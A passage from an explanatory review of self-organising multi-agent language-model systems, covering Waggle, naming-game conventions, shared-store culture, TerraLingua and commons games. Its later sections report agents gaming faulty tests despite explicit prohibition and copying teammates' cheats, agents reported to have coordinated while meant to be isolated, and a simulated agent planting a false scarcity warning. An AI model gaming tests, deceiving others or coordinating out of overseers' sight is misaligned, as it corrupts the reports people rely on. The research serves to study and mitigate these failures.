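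Moonshot advertises the swarm as having no predefined roles or workflows. Its members and their tasks are not predefined, but its hierarchy is. *SwarmBench* (2026), a test of such orchestrators, defines an agent swarm as a hierarchy under a single orchestrator, which decides each subagent's role, model, tools and instructions. Subagents in Kimi's swarm report back to the central orchestrator, as in Leavitt's wheel, so another agent imposes their structure.

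### One rule for every agent

Waggle has no orchestrator. Every agent runs the same small language model, a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and has only local information. It receives the task, its private information, an action that a simple program suggests from that information, recent signals from its neighbours, its current commitment and its remaining budget. It has no name or role and doesn't know how many agents there are. Its neighbours are identified only by random labels that change with every task.

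From this, the agent simultaneously decides what to do, what to signal to which neighbours, and whether to adopt or change a commitment. Each signal contains a claim, with ratings for how new it is, how much support it has and how much it conflicts with other evidence. A signal has a limited lifetime, which gets shorter whenever an agent passes it on. Old claims therefore fade, like an ant's scent trail that no other ant renews.

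Agents can find the largest number in a list that is split between them without any one agent collecting the whole list. Suppose one agent holds 97 and signals this to its neighbours. They hold smaller numbers, so they pass the claim on, and agents that receive it from several sides commit to 97. If a signal then arrives from an agent that holds 99, an agent that had committed to 97 can drop its commitment, warn its neighbours and start spreading 99.

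Zou and colleagues trained this rule by imitation. GPT-4o decided what to do in 6,912 situations, seeing only what one agent would see, and the small model learned to copy its decisions. Further training made the model's decisions more consistent when the neighbours' labels and order changed, and taught it to predict how the signals around it would change in the next round. In tests where strong contrary evidence arrived late, agents with the full training dropped the old answer and built a new one 88.5% of the time, compared with 80% for agents trained only by imitation.

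Identical, anonymous agents can be unable to elect a leader. If four of them form a ring and have the same information and the same deterministic rule, then whenever one declares itself leader, the other three must do so too. Zou and colleagues prove a general version of this result. In their leader-election tests, giving agents random priorities for the duration of a task helped mainly in networks with this kind of symmetry. The agents in Riedl's guessing game also needed something to make them differ.

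### Waggle against designed teams

| Success on Silo-Bench (%) | 16 agents | 32 agents | 64 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waggle | 86.3 | 79.0 | 58.2 |
| Small models trained on a larger model's examples | 79.0 | 69.0 | 43.7 |
| Hand-written local rule | 77.6 | 69.7 | 15.0 |
| Simple messages | 74.7 | 67.0 | 14.3 |
| ARG-Designer | 19.9 | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| G-Designer | 14.0 | 13.6 | 16.0 |

The hand-written rule and the simple messages are the fairest comparisons, because the teams using them had the same network and suggested actions as Waggle. Waggle led the hand-written rule by about 9 points with 16 agents and by 43 points with 64. With only 4 or 8 agents, the hand-written rule succeeded every time and Waggle 98% of the time, though Waggle sent fewer messages. A learned rule therefore seems most useful in groups too large for a simple rule to coordinate.

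Much of this advantage may come from training in general. Another method that trained small models on a larger model's examples reached 43.7% with 64 agents, nearly three times the score of the hand-written rule.

The designed graphs were more competitive on the grid, where Zou and colleagues measured scores relative to Waggle's score with eight agents. With 64 agents, Waggle scored 1.04 and ARG-Designer scored 0.88. Agents that could not communicate scored 0.63, slightly more than those with the hand-written rule.

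Zou and colleagues also doubled the group to 128 agents without retraining. Waggle's success rate on Silo-Bench fell from 68.5% to 56.8%, while the hand-written rule's fell from 15.4% to 8.6%. The 68.5% comes from a new set of runs with 64 agents and is ten points higher than the figure in the table, so Waggle's score differed between experiments with 64 agents by almost as much as it fell when the group doubled. A modest fall is plausible because information spreads quickly even in a sparse network. If each agent has three neighbours, a message can at best reach 64 agents in five steps and 128 in six.

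The rule transferred reasonably well to new tasks. Waggle trained on two of the grid tasks but also had the highest scores on three others. On an anonymous version of the *AgentsNet* coordination tests, it solved 61% of cases without further training, compared with 55% for the hand-written rule and 48% for the untrained model. It did worse than the hand-written rule on one of the five kinds of problem.

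To use Waggle in a new setting, somebody still has to write a program that translates the setting into Waggle's standard format, suggests actions and checks which ones are legal. The rule also can't simply be copied into a different model. Zou and colleagues found similar benefits with Llama 3.1, but they had to train that model separately.

Waggle comes closest of these systems to emergent organisation. No agent has authority over the others, and the agents' interactions determine which claims spread, who commits to them and when the group changes its mind. But the designers supplied the rule the agents follow, much as Shoham and Tennenholtz gave all their robots the same learning rule. In the language tasks, the agents also worked within a network they had not chosen. The surrounding software determined how signals expired and allowed commitments to be reversed. When Zou and colleagues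 removed the ability to reverse commitments or handle conflicts, groups almost stopped recovering from wrong answers.

### Reading a structure that nobody drew

Guo and colleagues' search produces the most readable structures, because each one is an English sentence, but a team may not work the way its sentence describes. In one run, the instructions made Agent 2 the main leader and Agent 1 a secondary one. According to the Critic, Agent 2 gave no clear instructions and often stayed silent, while Agent 3, which had no leadership role, took the initiative and found most of the items.

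A drawing of a generated graph shows only which agents may talk to which. In Kimi's swarm, an engineer can reconstruct the team afterwards by reading the role and instructions that the orchestrator wrote for each subagent. It is much harder to find out why the orchestrator divided one task and not another, because that depends on what the model learned in training. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and advises users to state its limits explicitly. This is sensible, but it requires users to foresee what the model might do.

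Waggle's signals can also be read one at a time, but there is no plan or organisation chart to compare them with. Zou and colleagues labelled the records afterwards to identify stages such as recruiting support and reopening a decision. To find out why a group of 64 agents had settled on a false claim, someone would have to trace the claim through many agents, none of which saw the whole exchange. Zou and colleagues warn that false observations or malicious messages could spread in this way, and recommend verifying where evidence came from and requiring human approval for actions with serious consequences.

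## Conventions, cultures and misconduct that no one designed

A false claim can spread through a Waggle group because each agent reacts only to its neighbours. A group of agents can settle on a word, a habit or a method of cheating in much the same way, even if nobody asked them to agree.

### Agreeing on a name

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had language models play the *naming game*. In each round, two randomly chosen agents pick a letter from the same list. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent can see its own last five rounds, including its partners' choices. It is prompted to maximise its own points and isn't told that it belongs to a group.

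Suppose four agents choose between two letters. Agents 1 and 2 start with Q, and agents 3 and 4 start with M. The percentages show how often Llama 3.1 70B made each choice when the researchers gave it the same history.

| Meeting | Points for each | Most likely next choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (Q) and 3 (M) | −50 | Agent 1 switches to M (95%), agent 3 to Q (99.5%) |
| 2 (Q) and 3 (Q) | +100 | Both stay with Q (over 99%) |
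| 1 (M) and 4 (M) | +100 | Both stay with M (99% or more) |
| 2 (Q) and 4 (M) | −50 | Agent 2 switches to M (94%), agent 4 to Q (84%) |

The agents keep using a letter that worked and usually copy their partner's after a failure. Shoham and Tennenholtz's robots also reached conventions by trial and error, but a designer wrote their learning rule, while these agents' rule came from the model.

In every group of 24 agents, the members came to agree on one of ten letters. This took at most 15 population rounds with three of the four models, and longer with Llama 2, the oldest. A population round is a unit of time that grows with the size of the group. Groups of 200 also reached agreement in a similar number of population rounds.

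Some letters won much more often than others, even though all were equally good. In some cases the individual agents already had a favourite. When they could choose from the whole alphabet, for example, most started with A, and the group always settled on it. But groups also favoured particular letters when their members had no initial preference.

The last row of the table shows how this can happen. Agents 2 and 4 have mirror-image histories of one success followed by one failure, but the agent that used Q is more likely to switch than the agent that used M. With an empty memory, the model chose M in 50.8% of 10,000 trials, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split, so testing a single agent at the start would have revealed no bias. By the third interaction, it chose M 56% of the time on average across the eight most likely histories. Each agent that switches to M makes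 M more likely to succeed for the next one, so the imbalance grows.

Flint Ashery and colleagues then tested how large a minority it takes to overturn a convention. They took groups that had agreed on one letter and added agents that always used the other. Experiments with people suggest that a minority of about 25% can change a convention. For the language models, the threshold ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. The 2% was a single added agent in a group of 48 Llama 3 agents. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned their less favoured letter even when no agents were added. The models' thresholds aren't strictly comparable, because the Llama 3 agents had shorter memories and were in a larger group.

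### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied the same game in groups of up to thousands of agents. Calling a language model for every move would have been too expensive, but with two words and a memory of five rounds, an agent can have only 1,365 different histories. The researchers recorded how likely each model was to choose each word after each history, and a program then played the game using these probabilities. The results closely matched those of games with the models themselves.

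The words came in socially sensitive pairs, such as "man" and "woman". When GPT-4o agents had to choose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time. This rose to 72% for groups of 10, 98% for groups of 100 and practically 100% for groups of 1,000. A few chance matches early on can decide the result in a small group, but as groups grow, chance mostly averages out and a slight difference in how agents respond to their histories decides it.

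Interaction could also reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Individual preferences also did not predict how groups would differ between models. When the choice was between "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly identical preferences across the four models, yet groups settled on "her" with two of the models and on "his" with the other two.

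The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the word pair, and large Llama groups failed to agree on two of the eleven pairs. A test with ten agents may therefore be a poor predictor of what a thousand will do. Flint and colleagues call these effects collective misalignment, meaning that the group's choice differs from its members' initial preferences, not that it is harmful. All the agents in a group used the same model and any two could interact, so groups with mixed models or a fixed network may behave differently.

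### Three agents and a decaying store

Agents can also coordinate by changing surroundings that others encounter later, which biologists call *stigmergy*. Termites, for example, build by responding to what other termites have already built. In *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, Jones and Hauert (2026) gave three language-model agents a shared store of text records that they could read and write. The agents could also message one another, but they began every cycle with no memory of earlier cycles.

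As a record in the store aged, more and more of its letters turned into errors, and after about 16 cycles the system deleted it. A record lasted longer only if an agent read and rewrote it. Nobody had given the agents any work, but the prompt told them to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work.

Jones and Hauert ran this system ten times, for 100 cycles each, with mixtures of Claude, Kimi and Gemini models. The agents found three ways of managing the store. In four runs, they kept adding to a few large records, and 38% to 52% of the stored text they read was corrupt. In another four, they wrote new records each cycle and read them in the next, which reduced this to between 5% and 18%. In the last two, they created 824 and 1,690 records with descriptive names. No agent opened many of these records, but the names didn't decay, so the list of names served as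 a memory.

Jones and Hauert looked for a lasting culture by counting invented names and phrases that stayed in regular use for at least 20 cycles, longer than any single record could survive. Some names lasted almost the whole run. In all ten runs, themes also recurred over long periods in a more structured way than in shuffled copies of the same text.

This is good evidence that the agents kept renewing shared material. As Jones and Hauert acknowledge, it doesn't show that decay caused the renewal, because they had no runs without decay. They also didn't compare the group with a single agent using the same store, which might have produced something similar by rewriting its own notes.

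The agents chose what to write about and how to organise it, but a few words in the prompt strongly influenced those choices. When they were not told to do something, the agents tended to look around, find nothing and stop. When told to research, create and play, they tended to start with project management or imitation academic papers. The prompt also gave the current cycle number, which probably explains why the agents in every run began naming records after cycles.

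### A society that can die out

In *TerraLingua* (2026), twenty agents started on a 50 × 50 grid and had to find food to survive. None could live for more than 100 steps. They could share or steal energy, send messages to agents nearby, and have offspring. They could also leave *artifacts*, which were notes that other agents could read, change or destroy. Nobody assigned them roles or a common goal. They all used the same DeepSeek model, but most versions of the experiment gave them different personality traits, which their offspring inherited with random changes.

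The researchers ran each version five times for up to 3,000 steps.

| Version | Average time before the population died out or the run ended (steps) | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents can't see artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Prompt gives only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Agents see the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
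| Plentiful food, and agents see the last 20 steps | 419 | 3.7 |

The agents in the creative version wrote the most, but their populations barely outlived the founders. Populations with plentiful food didn't last long either, though this may have been because of their longer memory, since longer memory also shortened survival when food was scarce.

Shared notes seem to have helped agents cooperate without helping the population last. The best test of coordination through the environment is the version with hidden artifacts, in which agents couldn't see one another's notes. These agents were less altruistic and more aggressive than in any other version, but their populations lasted longest. The researchers suggest that having less to read made it easier to survive.

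In one run, an agent left a note ordering everyone to report to a particular square and threatening those who refused. Other notes then called for independence, and a later one threatened to destroy anyone who collaborated without authorisation. Another agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and wrote in its private reasoning that it wanted to keep others out of its way.

These episodes show what agents wrote, including a note demanding obedience, but not whether anyone obeyed. The behaviour measures have a similar weakness because another language model labelled the records, and it could have mistaken talk about organisation for actual organisation. Its list of labels included cooperation, conflict and hierarchy. The researchers had also imposed the physical rules, the personality traits and the prompt, and they attribute some of the agents' cooperativeness to the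 way companies train language models.

### How cheating spreads

Order that no one designed can also be harmful. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents that were supposed to be isolated had organised among themselves. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* also includes this case.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied harmful behaviour in 17 controlled experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. For example, a test for a function that adds two numbers might wrongly expect 2 + 2 to equal 5. An honest agent can submit correct code that fails the test, or stop and report the fault. A cheating agent adds a line that returns 5 whenever both inputs are 2. The instructions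 explicitly forbade such cheating.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, they could also read the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, which a program marked as accepted if it passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those figures come from one model, gpt-5.6-luna, which Vaid used for most of the experiments. In a later experiment, a single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra. But Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

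The designer's rule for accepting work encouraged the first cheating, although no one had designed the cheating itself. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. Thirty of 68 single agents cheated when given this sentence, and only 4 of 68 agents in teams cheated after Vaid removed it.

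Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest work. The record did not show whether the system had accepted the code. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of agents cheating on the first problem reached 30% three rounds after cheating first appeared among them. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

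Some of this may have had other causes, since failure alone can push agents towards cheating. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, compared with none of those that had an empty record. The habit didn't last in the networks, where all 3,055 agents followed the rules on a second problem. It lasted longer when an agent continued in the same conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record.

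### The case for deliberate institutions

If harmful habits can form on their own, people may need to design institutions before that happens. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev et al., 2025) distinguishes agent markets that people create intentionally from those that emerge unplanned, and argues for designing such markets in advance.

Some experiments test how agents share a resource without binding rules. In GovSim, which Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) describe in *Cooperate or Collapse*, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Whatever they leave each month doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons a month, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each takes 12, the stock recovers only to 80 tons after the first month and 40 after the second, which is too little for each to take 12 again.

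Across this game and two similar ones, the best model, GPT-4o, made the resource last for twelve months in 53% of runs. Many other models never did. Agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by 22% more than those that could, but talking didn't protect the group from a selfish newcomer, who cut GPT-4o's survival rate to 33%. Adding one sentence that told agents how much each could take without shrinking the resource, if everyone took the same amount, extended survival by an average of four months. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

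Leadership can also help, depending on the leader. In the harvesting game of Faulkner and colleagues, elected leaders did better on average than appointed ones. With GPT-4o and truthful agents, however, groups did best under an appointed leader whose persona valued the whole group. They scored 221 for welfare, compared with 179 under elected leaders, 118 without a leader and 101 under an appointed competitive leader. A designer who can identify a good leader may therefore do better by appointing one, but an election gives some protection against a bad choice.

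In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write the rules themselves. The agents in this version of the fishing game proposed laws as short computer programs and put them to a majority vote. The system enforced the laws automatically, so an agent couldn't ignore a catch limit. Rehm tested eight newer models, with five runs each.

When fish were plentiful, 75% of runs with laws reached the end without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of runs without laws. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the difference was no longer significant after Rehm corrected for the study's six comparisons (p rose from 0.035 to 0.211).

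Laws hardly helped under the worst scarcity. In that version, the lake shrank until it could provide only 28 units of fish a round, enough for four agents at 7 units each but not for five. Agents starved in all 40 runs without laws and in 39 of the 40 with laws. The agents often proposed removing members but almost always voted against it. Across all levels of scarcity, only 1.6% of these proposals passed when the preview named who would be removed.

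Rehm then replayed one such law to the voters in different forms. The law passed 8% of the time when the preview named the agent it would remove, and 55% when the removal would happen later and the preview named nobody. Most voters mentioned the removal in their reasons even when it was delayed, so most had not overlooked it.

Starting the group with a treasury of 100 units raised success under the worst scarcity from 2.5% to 27.5%, mostly because agents voted to share it and nobody had to leave. The agents wrote the laws, but Rehm had decided how they could vote, what the preview showed and whether there was a treasury, and all three affected what the group could achieve.

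### Rules that agents ignore

Most rules in agent teams are only instructions in a prompt. Every agent in Vaid's experiments was told not to cheat, but under some conditions nearly all of them cheated. Dochkina's proposal that only humans may change a system's values would stop agents from rewriting such a rule, but they could still break it.

Checking the work afterwards didn't solve the problem either. The table combines three of Vaid's experiments with gpt-5.6-luna, so only rows from the same experiment are strictly comparable.

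| Experiment | What an agent saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | An accepted cheat | 96% |
| Audit | The same cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| AI reviewer | A cheat that the reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| Warning | An unmarked cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |
| Warning | An accepted cheat and the same warning | 82% |

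The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but a third of the agents that saw the cheats still cheated. One explanation is that agents treat acceptance as permission, which fits the large effect of changing only the label. But a cheat also shows other agents how to pass the test. Every honest solution failed the faulty test, so a teammate's cheat was often the only example of code that passed, and it stayed in the record for others to copy even after the reviewer rejected it.

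Warnings worked much better before the system accepted a cheat than afterwards. In the large networks, where the system accepted nothing, warnings from honest agents kept cheating to 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings. Vaid also cites an experiment by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported cheating to the group but had no tools to stop it.

Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, getting warnings to the team before acceptance, and giving honest agents a way to reverse an acceptance. Deleting rejected cheats from the shared record might also help, since agents could no longer copy the code, but Vaid has not yet tested this.
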